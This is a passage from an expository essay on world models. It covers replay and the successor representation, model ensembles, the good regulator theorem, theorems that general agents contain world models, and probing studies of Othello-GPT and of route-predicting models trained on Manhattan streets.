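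Momennejad, Otto and colleagues used brain scans to look for the replay itself in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*. Their 24 participants played thieves who learned which way to go in a building and which cash register to rob. The money in the registers then changed, and participants learned the new amounts without going back to the entrance. The more their brain activity during rest periods resembled the pattern for an earlier part of the game, the more likely they were to choose the right way in afterward. People whose brains responded more strongly to surprising amounts also showed more replay. These findings are correlational, but a Dyna-like process would produce them.

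The thieves' choice at the entrance is also a small example of combining models of different parts of the world. They had learned the building's layout and the contents of the registers at different times, and the choice depended on both.

A planner can also train habits just by acting well. In *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, Zhu, Syan and colleagues (2026) had people move a robotic handle through small mazes, ten times each. One group could see the walls and the other could only feel them. In both groups, the model that best fitted people's movements shifted from planning toward cached values with practice. People relied more on cached values in familiar spots. They also did so farther from the target, which fits the idea that planning gets noisier with distance. The model-free part seldom reached the target when run alone,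 so its useful values in the combined model must have come largely from routes that the planner had found.

### The successor representation

Some behavior that looks like a mixture of planning and habit may come from a single method that stores something in between. A cached value records how much reward lies ahead, and a transition model records only the next step. A *successor representation* records which places lie ahead and how soon the agent tends to reach them. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets it out, for a given policy,

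M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(Sₜ = s′) | S₀ = s]

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′)R(s′)

The first line adds up expected future visits to place s′ when starting from s, giving later visits less weight. The second multiplies each total by the reward at that place.

Suppose a red door leads through a red hallway to a box with $10, and a blue door leads through a blue hallway to a box with $1. Each box is two steps from its door, so with γ at 0.9, the red door is worth 0.81 × 10 = $8.10 and the blue door is worth $0.81. Someone is then taken straight to the hallways and finds that the experimenter has swapped the money. The stored visits are still right, so blue becomes the better door as soon as the new rewards are put in.

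If the experimenter swaps the routes instead, so that the red hallway now leads to the $1 box, the person can learn this in the hallway too. But the stored visits for the red door will still point to the $10 box until the person goes through that door again. A planner would adapt to either change immediately, while a learner with ordinary cached values would adapt to neither.

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people in this way, using sequences of pictures that ended in rewards. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* also describes this task. People changed their preferences more when the rewards were swapped than when the routes were swapped. They still adapted partly to the new routes, but took longer to answer. A pure successor representation predicts no adaptation to new routes, so the researchers concluded that people combine one with some planning.

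The earlier tests therefore cannot distinguish a planner from an animal with a successor representation. Such an animal would pass a devaluation test, show latent learning and look model-based in the two-step task without simulating any steps. Only a change in the routes, such as a closed door, distinguishes the two.

### Several predictors of the same thing

If you lift an empty milk carton that you think is full, your arm shoots up, and then you quickly adjust. In 1998 Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato proposed that the brain makes this adjustment using many pairs of models. One model in each pair predicts what a movement will feel like, and the other produces commands suited to the same conditions. The more accurate a pair's predictions are, the more its commands influence the movement.

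The simplest way to do this is with Bayes' rule. If model i has weight wᵢ and gave probability pᵢ to what actually happened, its new weight is

wᵢ ← wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ

Suppose a "full" model and an "empty" model each start with a weight of 0.5. The carton then moves in a way that had a probability of 0.8 under the empty model and 0.2 under the full model. The empty model's weight becomes 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. After a second such movement, it becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

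This rule adjusts slowly when conditions change. After ten such events in a row, it would take ten equally strong events in the other direction to make the weights equal again. Letting old evidence fade speeds up the adjustment. If the calculation includes a 10% chance before each event that conditions have switched, the empty model's weight never rises above about 0.96, and two contrary events are enough to give the full model the larger weight.

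In Wolpert and Kawato's scheme, the weights also control learning. The pair with the most weight learns most from each error, so practice with light objects doesn't overwrite what the brain has learned about heavy ones. Masahiko Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato simulated the scheme in 2001 with an arm moving several objects. The pairs specialized in different objects, and blending their commands let the arm handle new objects with properties between those of the familiar ones. When the simulated arm learned to associate an object's shape with how heavy it was, it also made the milk-carton mistake. If the shape was misleading, it picked the wrong pair and then corrected itself during the movement.

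Blending actions doesn't always work. If one controller steers left around a tree and another steers right, averaging their actions steers into the tree. It is often safer to combine the predictions and then choose a single action.

Machine learning engineers do this with ensembles. They train several copies of a transition model on different samples of the same data, and the planner uses all of them. This helps with errors like the imaginary gap in the rat's wall, which made a false route look worth 0.81 when the real one was worth 0.73. Suppose only one model in five contains the gap, and the other four predict that the rat will bump into the wall, lose a step and then take the real route, for a value of 0.66. The average value of the false route is then 0.69, so the rat takes the real one. In 2018 Kurtland Chua and colleagues used an ensemble to control a simulated running robot and matched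 a strong model-free method with an eighth as much experience. However, the copies learn from much the same data, so they can all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading.

### The Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who cofounded the brain-research company Numenta, has proposed a much larger system of this kind. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, has a broadly similar structure throughout, and many neuroscientists describe it as made up of small repeated units called cortical columns. According to Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory, each column learns models of whole objects. For example, a column that receives touch from one fingertip learns what the finger will feel at each location on a cup. The column can then predict the next sensation from a movement, so it contains a small transition model.

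The columns then vote. Suppose one finger feels something that could be a cup, a can or a bowl, a second feels something that could be a cup or a jug, and a third feels something that could be a cup or a can. Only a cup fits all three, so one grasp can identify an object that a single finger would need several touches to identify. Hawkins and two colleagues found this speedup in simulations in 2017. Voting here combines evidence from different places on the same object, whereas Wolpert and Kawato use weights to choose between competing explanations of the same evidence.

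In 2025 Hawkins, Niels Leadholm and Viviane Clay extended the theory to objects made of other objects, such as a cup with a logo on it. They suggested that connections between regions of the cortex link a model of the logo to a location on the model of the cup. These links would combine models of different parts of the world, which voting alone doesn't do.

The theory also has a working implementation, called Monty. In 2025, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested how well it recognized simulated household objects and their orientation. It learned quickly, could add new objects without forgetting old ones, and recognized objects faster when several of its modules voted. It also used its models to decide where to move its sensor next. These are advantages, but recognizing objects that stay still falls far short of making good decisions in a changing world.

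Monty's performance also can't establish that the cortex works like this, and the evidence that it does is weak. The theory needs columns to track locations on objects. In 2021 Xiaoyang Long and Sheng-Jia Zhang reported cells in the touch area of the rat cortex that track the rat's position in its enclosure, rather than locations on objects. Some neuroscientists doubt that columns are functional units at all. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that columns vary so much between species, and even between individuals, that they may have no function of their own. The theory is best treated as an interesting hypothesis about the brain and a reasonable design for a machine.

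### Fast intuition with a world model

AlphaZero and MuZero pair a network that suggests moves with a search that checks them. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a planner needs such suggestions. Its planner used images to control simulated bodies and objects. It tried hundreds of action sequences in a learned world model and refined the best ones.

The researchers first replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which makes no prediction errors. In a block-pushing task, success rose only from 66% to 77%. In a task about going through a doorway, it fell slightly, from 88% to 86%. In 127 of the 139 failures at block-pushing, none of the action sequences they checked would have reached the goal. The planner failed because it never tried the right actions, which a better world model couldn't fix.

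Gao and colleagues then added an "intuition model", trained on successful demonstrations to predict which actions suit a given start and goal. The planner began its search from the most similar demonstration and scored each candidate using both models. Success rose to 95% in block-pushing and 99% in the doorway task. Most of the gain came from starting the search from a demonstration.

In a third task, moving a jointed arm to a target, starting from demonstrations cut success from 83% to 65%. A "reliability gate" dealt with this by checking beforehand whether the intuition model scored the retrieved demonstration clearly above random actions, and switching intuition off if it didn't. This resembles the arbitration by reliability that Daw and colleagues proposed, but it is much cruder, because its thresholds were set by hand and it makes one decision for a whole batch of attempts. The intuition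 model also depends on someone having already done the task successfully.

### Combined models or a collection of heuristics?

A system with many parts could be just a collection of heuristics, local rules that work in familiar cases. Each rule might recommend an action without predicting anything, and together they might perform very well. What evidence would show that a system combines models instead?

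Each part of the system has to make predictions that can be right or wrong, and changing one part should have the right effect even in combinations the system has never encountered. Suppose a building has ten doors, each open or locked, for 1,024 possible arrangements. A system that has a map and keeps a separate record of each door needs at most ten updates to plan a route through any arrangement. A heuristic such as "if the third door is locked, turn right" fails when the door on the right is also locked. If a system learns about each door separately and then does well in new arrangements, that is strong evidence that it combines what it knows.

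Another test changes which model is accurate without changing the reward. Suppose a robot has one model for dry floors and another for wet ones, and someone wets the floor in a room where slipping doesn't reduce its reward. If the robot weights its models by how well they predict, the wet-floor model will take over anyway, and the robot will be careful when it first comes to a staircase. A robot that switches between rules only when its reward drops would not switch until it had fallen down the stairs.

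With an artificial system, researchers can also change one part directly. If they make the wet-floor model predict longer slides, the robot should brake earlier on wet floors and behave as before on dry ones. They could do this even if the robot had models of only some situations, which is consistent with a formal result about competent agents.

Many large language models contain many subnetworks, which engineers call experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. Having these experts doesn't by itself mean that a language model contains several models of the world. When the company Mistral examined the routing in its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division by subject. Text about biology and text about philosophy went to much the same experts, and the patterns it did find had more to do with syntax. Such a model may still contain several models of the world,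 but they needn't match its experts, and finding them means looking at what its internal activity represents.

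## Does general competence require a world model?

A system might also act competently with no model at all. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued for this in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his view as the claim that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behavior can emerge from loops of sensing and acting, with no need to learn explicit representations.

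Herbert, a robot in Brooks's laboratory, collected soda cans from offices. When it reached a can, its arm began to move because the wheels had stopped turning, without any message from the part that had found the can. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Herbert did not predict what would happen next, so it had no predictions to correct if someone moved the can. Relying on current sensor readings avoids the work of building a model and the risk that the model will go out of date.

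Richens and colleagues accept that later work has largely supported Brooks, since engineers have built model-free agents that can handle a wide range of tasks. But they suspect that these agents have learned world models without anyone intending it.

### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to refute Brooks, because it would make a model necessary. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

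*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the standard example of a thermostat, which measures random changes in the outside temperature and adjusts the heating to keep a room at a steady temperature. Conant and Ashby proved, roughly, that the best thermostat, if it has no needless complexity, always responds to the same outside temperature with the same setting, and they counted this fixed rule as a model of the weather.

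By that standard, almost any reliable habit counts as a model. If one setting happens to work best in all weather, a thermostat stuck at that setting is a model. So is a rat that has learned only to turn left, as long as the food stays in the west arm. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says that the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has ever seen on a math paper. Making a model usually involves reconstructing something about a system from information about it, and the theorem does not show that a regulator has to do this.

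In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove, as a replacement, that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs can be trivial, so Brooks could accept this theorem too.

### What the 2025 theorem assumes

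Richens and colleagues assume much more about the agent, and so they can prove much more. Their conclusion is about a world model in the strict sense, a transition model. If an agent can reach enough different goals, then anyone who can see which actions it chooses for which goals can approximately calculate the environment's transition probabilities. The premises are these:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
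- The agent sees the whole current state.
- The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same goal and the same history always lead to the same action.
- The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's failure rate is at most δ, compared with the best possible agent.

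For example, someone might ask a maintenance robot to repair a machine through a series of steps, or else to find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time. So δ measures how far the robot falls short of what is achievable, however hard the goal is.

Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or how it works inside, so it could have learned by a model-free method. They also don't assume that it is rational in the economist's sense, with consistent preferences among all its options.

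### Either-or goals

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to find out whether the robot's policy reflects this. We have the robot press either a red or a blue button and then push the door ten times. It achieves its goal if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times.

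The robot can't affect how often the door opens. Its only real decision is which button to press, and it has to decide before its first push.

| k | Chance of success with red (at most k openings) | Chance of success with blue (more than k) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

As we raise k, a perfect robot switches from blue to red at 3. That is the median number of openings in ten pushes, so we estimate that the door opens with probability 0.3. A robot that acted as if the door opened 60% of the time would not switch until 6, and it would lose most of its bets in between.

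An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but only if the two bets are about equally good there. With a δ of 0.1, the robot has to choose a bet at least 90% as good as the better one, so in this example it still has to switch at 3. With a δ of 0.4 it could also switch at 2, because 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62.

After each push, the robot has to get back to the door, which is possible because the proof assumes that every state is reachable from every other. The goals have no deadline, so a good enough policy always gets back eventually, and the rest of the building doesn't affect the calculation. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

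Richens and colleagues point out that their procedure complements planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning is used to find a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning to infer the goal from a model and a policy, and their procedure to infer the model from a policy and its goals.

### How accurate the model has to be

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

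|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push uses two subgoals, one for getting to the door and pushing and one for the result, and pressing the button uses one more, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for 25 pushes and 0.053 for 100 pushes, which make a goal of depth 201. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. For an agent that hardly ever falls short, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster, almost in proportion to 1/n.

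Longer goals can offset a high failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, needs a goal depth of 451 for the same limit of 0.105. Long goals are so demanding that an agent needs accurate knowledge to be even slightly good at all of them.

The formula is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, then at a depth of 201 and a δ of 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0105, which is more than P itself. The agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the premises. A competent agent's model can therefore omit rare events, including very important ones.

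### An agent with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then had to choose between bets simpler than those above.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50, and it leveled off at 0.031. Being good at long goals on average seems to be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a small environment.

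For agents that had learned from only 500 steps, the error was 0.171 at depth 10 and never fell below 0.155. Longer goals helped little, presumably because these agents were wrong about the environment and the procedure was recovering their mistakes. Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong.

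However, these agents were model-based by design. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether one can extract a model from behavior, but not of whether an agent built without a model would form one.

### Agents that care only about what happens next

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that must be achieved immediately after its first action and still have a policy that reveals nothing about the probability of any particular transition, so the problem is not specific to their method.

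Such an agent only has to know which action is best. It goes left if left leads to food 90% of the time and right 10%, but it would also go left if the chances were 3% and 2%. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

Simple conditioned responses are much like this. A pigeon that pecks at photographs of people gets food at once or not at all, and the theorem gives no reason to think it has a model of how the feeder works. (It might have one anyway. Rats turned out to know more about their levers than they needed to.)

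The theorem doesn't apply to a rat that has learned a long route by caching values, either. The route has many steps, but they all serve one goal, and recovering the whole transition function requires observing the agent's choices for many goals. An agent must have a model when it has to reach many different goals, at least some of which take several steps.

Herbert had only one job, and could do it by responding to whatever it sensed at the time. It never had to predict how a door would behave over the next hundred pushes, which it couldn't tell by looking at the door. Herbert and the theorem therefore conflict only if we take Herbert as evidence about what a much more versatile agent would need.

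### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, δ has to be below one half. A robot that chose its button by flipping a coin would pick the better bet half the time, so it would always do at least half as well as the best possible robot. Yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. When δ is below one half, the robot has to favor the better bet whenever the two bets differ enough. The guarantee is looser than before, since with P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and 100 pushes, the limit on the error is about 0.079 instead of 0.053.

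The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same and the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can still be competent because the goals in the proof have no deadline. Once the robot has pressed a button, it can wander at random, and sooner or later it will happen to push the door enough times. It only needs to know which bet is better, and it could even achieve its goal without finding out that it had.

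This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the environment's actual state. If the goals are stated in terms of what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the true probabilities, for example when everything looks the same to it. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false, because wandering would no longer be good enough. The extension is correct, but we can learn little from it about agents that have to navigate when they can only partly observe their surroundings, which is what most people would want to know.

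Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so requiring competence at all of them is a strong assumption, and much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the robot must bet either that the door will open on one push or that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, the robot should bet on it staying shut for three pushes (probability 0.34) but not for four (0.24). From the switch between three and four, we can infer that the probability of opening is between 0.28 and 0.32. For deterministic agents with a δ below one half, the error with such bets shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original formula.

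### Competence in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the premise that an agent keeps its failure rate below δ on every goal. They prove that no δ below 1 holds for all goals as depth increases if the policy is imperfect, deterministic and memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the goal and the current state.

The proof takes a goal at which the agent falls slightly short and repeats it. If the agent succeeds 95% as often as the best possible agent, then after 14 repetitions it succeeds less than half as often, and after 45 repetitions less than a tenth as often. This undercuts the idea that we could make the guarantee as tight as we like by considering ever longer goals, because for an imperfect agent of this kind δ grows with n. It doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose theorem concerns goals up to a fixed depth and whose proof uses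 only a small set of them.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. For each one they test the agent on a set of bets that depend only on that transition, and certify it if the agent's choices fit the true probability closely enough. With m pushes and a δ below one half, the error for a certified transition is at most

1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and 100 pushes, this is about 0.037, compared with 0.053 from the original formula. But the second term doesn't shrink with more pushes, so beyond about 250 pushes the original formula gives the tighter limit in this example.

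The test of the method used a maze of 625 cells and an agent that knew only parts of it well. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agent took nearly the best route to both. It moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification. Like the agents of Richens and colleagues, this one planned with an explicit model, so the result concerns locating reliable knowledge in an agent already known to have some.

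The certification step also needs the true probability, or a good estimate, for comparison, so it is useful for checking an agent in a simulator but not for learning about an environment nobody understands. Lu and colleagues explain why behavior alone isn't enough. If an agent does badly at some set of goals, one can always construct a different world in which the same behavior would count as competent. A rat that keeps walking into a closed door would be doing well if the door were open. We can't tell from this behavior whether the rat has an outdated model of the maze, plans badly with a correct one, or has no model and is acting on cached values.

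### Does the agent use the model?

In *General agents need world models*, a conference poster on the same theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to artificial general intelligence. Whether this conclusion follows from the theorem depends on what "model-free" means.

If "model-free" describes a training method, the theorem doesn't rule out a model-free route to general competence, because it places no restriction on training. It rules out a general agent whose *policy* lacks the information in a transition model, which suggests that model-free training, if it succeeded, would produce a policy containing that information. Training such an agent must therefore be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, and avoiding that work was one of the main attractions of model-free methods.

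A system can also contain information without using it. A table could list which button to press for each bet in the proof. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 pushes per bet, it would have about 200,000 entries. Someone could work out the transition probabilities from those entries, so the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense. Yet an agent that looked up its answers in the table would not predict or compare anything. Li and colleagues rejected a similar table for tic-tac-toe, and by their criteria this agent would have no world model.

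Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Strictly speaking, their theorem doesn't contradict Brooks's argument that intelligence doesn't need *explicit* representations.

A lookup table is not a realistic way to be generally competent, because it would have to cover every goal the agent might receive, and the number of possible goals quickly becomes enormous. An agent with limited memory has to produce its answers from something more compact, and a transition model with a planner is an obvious candidate. But the theorem doesn't assume limited memory, and limited memory doesn't rule out other compact methods. To find out how a particular agent chooses, researchers have to look for planning inside it.

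The competence premise also leaves out a common kind of competence, the ability to find things out as needed. The robot has to press a button before it has touched the door. If it could try the door twenty times first, it could bet well without any prior knowledge of doors. It would still need to estimate the probability, but it could do that on the spot. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents will have to do some of their learning this way where nobody can feasibly learn a model beforehand.

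Poor performance does not show that an agent lacks a world model. An agent might have an accurate model of its environment but plan badly. The procedure could then underestimate the model's accuracy, but a probe of the agent's internal activity might reveal it.

### Changed environments

All of this concerns new goals in a world whose rules stay the same, but flexible competence also includes coping when the rules change. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, proved that an agent must have learned a *causal* model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Such a model captures which things in the environment cause which others.

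Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose flipping a switch usually lights a lamp and warms a small box, both within a single time step. A transition model gives the probability of each combination of light and warmth after the switch is flipped, and an agent needs only these probabilities for any goal involving the lamp and the box. But the probabilities would be the same whether the lamp warmed the box or the warmth turned on the lamp. If someone fits a bulb that gives off no heat, the agent has to know which is true to predict whether the box will still get warm.

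A transition model holds some causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to reach many goals in an unchanging world.

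## What language models have learned about the worlds behind their text

The theorems about competent agents don't apply directly to a language model that has only been pretrained, because it has no goals to reach. It has learned to predict text without observing the world the text describes or, in some experiments, to predict the moves of a game without being given the board. In the process, it may have learned a model of that hidden world, or only which words tend to follow which.

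### Is next-word prediction conditioning?

In behaviorist terms, the text so far is a language model's stimulus and the next word is its response. Training strengthens correct responses. Each word the model writes becomes part of the stimulus for the next one, so a long answer is a chain of conditioned responses. Some behaviorists today think language models vindicate behaviorism, since the linguist Noam Chomsky had argued against Skinner that association could never account for language.

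Roitblat, in *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, offers much the same description as a criticism. He argues that a model contains nothing but statistical summaries of how contexts go with the next token, and that this repeats the core assumption of radical behaviorism, which does without internal states. (Radical behaviorism was Skinner's version, and he did allow for thoughts, as behavior that happens inside the skin.)

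As an account of the training, this fits only loosely. In pretraining the text continues in the same way whatever the network predicts, so Pavlovian conditioning is a closer match than instrumental conditioning. Call z_v the score that the network gives to token v before it turns its scores into probabilities. If the token that actually comes next is u, training pushes each score in proportion to

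1(v = u) − P(v)

where the first term is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for every other token. This is what happened minus what the network expected, which is also the form of λ − e in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose the network has read "the rat turned" and gives "left" a probability of 0.2 and "right" 0.5. If the next word is "left", its score gets a push of +0.8 and the score for "right" gets −0.5.

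But training on text provides no reward, only more text, so the rats that learned that one neutral cue follows another are a better comparison than Thorndike's cats.

The missing reward also changes how much the network can learn from each word. Suppose it had to learn the same sentence by guessing one token, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average policy-gradient push would be

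P(u) × [1(v = u) − P(v)]

which is the same push multiplied by the chance of guessing right. For "left" it is a fifth as large. If the network gives a word a probability of one in 50,000, it would need 50,000 guesses on average to earn one reward, while a network that learns by prediction gets almost the full push the first time it reads the word.

Next-word prediction isn't conditioning in the sense of learning from reward, though one of its formulas looks like a conditioning rule. Neither fact settles what the trained network computes. The Rescorla-Wagner rule adds up one strength per stimulus, while a large language model has dozens of layers between the text and its scores for the next word, and training adjusts all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses levels, because a person is a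 predictor of the next sensation in the same sense.

If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* goes further and argues that predicting tokens requires understanding the world. If a transcript records a physics professor's answer to a student, predicting that answer requires knowing some physics. This is plausible for a question nobody has asked before, but for a common question the network might predict the answer just as well by recalling similar transcripts. Experts disagree about which happens more. As *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever thinks the networks learn a world model because text is a "projection of the world", while computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati credits their success to approximate retrieval from vast training data.

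### Marcus's case

Marcus sides with the skeptics. He contrasts language models with ordinary software, which keeps explicit records. Even Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s stored the board and updated it after every move. In a language model, nobody can point to where all its information about a certain person is stored, or to a procedure for updating it. Marcus says people hoped an equivalent of these records would emerge from the data, but he argues from the models' mistakes that it hasn't.

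Most of Marcus's examples are from 2025. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen can't jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long reasoning before it answered, could be led into an illegal move within four to six moves. Grok 3 lost at tic-tac-toe, did not detect the loss, and kept playing. ChatGPT called the comedian Harry Shearer British, although thousands of pages, including his Wikipedia article, give his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus thinks the models manage the opening in chess by imitating recorded games, then go wrong in the middlegame, which has far too many positions to memorize.

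The missing records are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests, because a network could encode a chessboard in a pattern spread across hundreds of units, where nobody would notice it without a probe. His examples of mistakes are better evidence, but a model that makes an illegal move might have no representation of the board, an inaccurate one, or an accurate one that it fails to use. Marcus allows one exception, a result about the board game Othello, which was the only solid one he had seen for a generative system that reliably maintains a full model of even modest complexity.

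### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Because discs change color, a list of the moves doesn't directly show each disc's current color, which the next legal moves depend on.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible opening moves. On those games, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been relying on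 memorized games.

A two-layer probe could read the color of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of about 2%, compared with 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

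A simpler probe, which took only a weighted sum of the activity, did badly, so the two-layer probe might have been computing part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg settled this in 2023. The earlier probes had classified discs as black or white, but the network predicts both players' moves, and each move depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. When Nanda and his colleagues classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead, a weighted sum was right for more than 99% of squares. They could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activity, which worked about as well as the original method.

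In 2024 Adam Karvonen and three coauthors studied how the network computes the state of the board. It seems to use what they called a bag of heuristics, many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one procedure for flipping discs and apply it to every line. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4 and the squares next to it in that row are occupied, the discs there now belong to the player who moved.

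This finding is consistent with the earlier ones, though it is sometimes taken to refute them. The local rules produce an encoding of the whole board, and the interventions show that the network uses that encoding. Othello-GPT therefore has a state representation that it updates with heuristics.

The network had just about 25 million parameters and trained only on Othello. The result shows that prediction alone can produce a state representation that a network uses, but not how often this happens in models for which any one game is a tiny part of the training data.

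### The streets of Manhattan

Predicting a legal next move is a weak test of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players add one disk at a time to any of seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 disks. A model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

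They therefore propose two tests that look several steps ahead. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model allows some continuations after one and not the other.

Their main experiment used Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north". One model learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, a second from routes varied to mimic the effects of traffic, and a third from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the three models' routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

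Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. A route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Passes compression test | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 69% | 8% |
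| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The first two models usually fail to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent, and nearly all their routes fail when one turn in ten is a detour. Yet these models score well on the usual measures of whether a model has learned the city, and a probe can read their location from their activity.

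Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's directions. They added a nonexistent street only when a route made no sense without it. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A model with the right map might produce a few bad routes by accident, so for comparison they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real map.

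The random-walk model did far better on detours, probably because its training data included wandering routes, whereas shortest-route data contains no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. It still failed the compression test half the time, so a system can handle most detours without a fully coherent map.

The two versions of Othello-GPT performed very differently on the same tests. The version trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time, and nearly all of its games stayed legal despite detours. The version trained on championship games essentially never passed, and with detours on 10% of moves, only 5% of its games stayed legal. Championship players avoid legal moves that are bad, so their games don't show the difference between a bad move and an illegal one.

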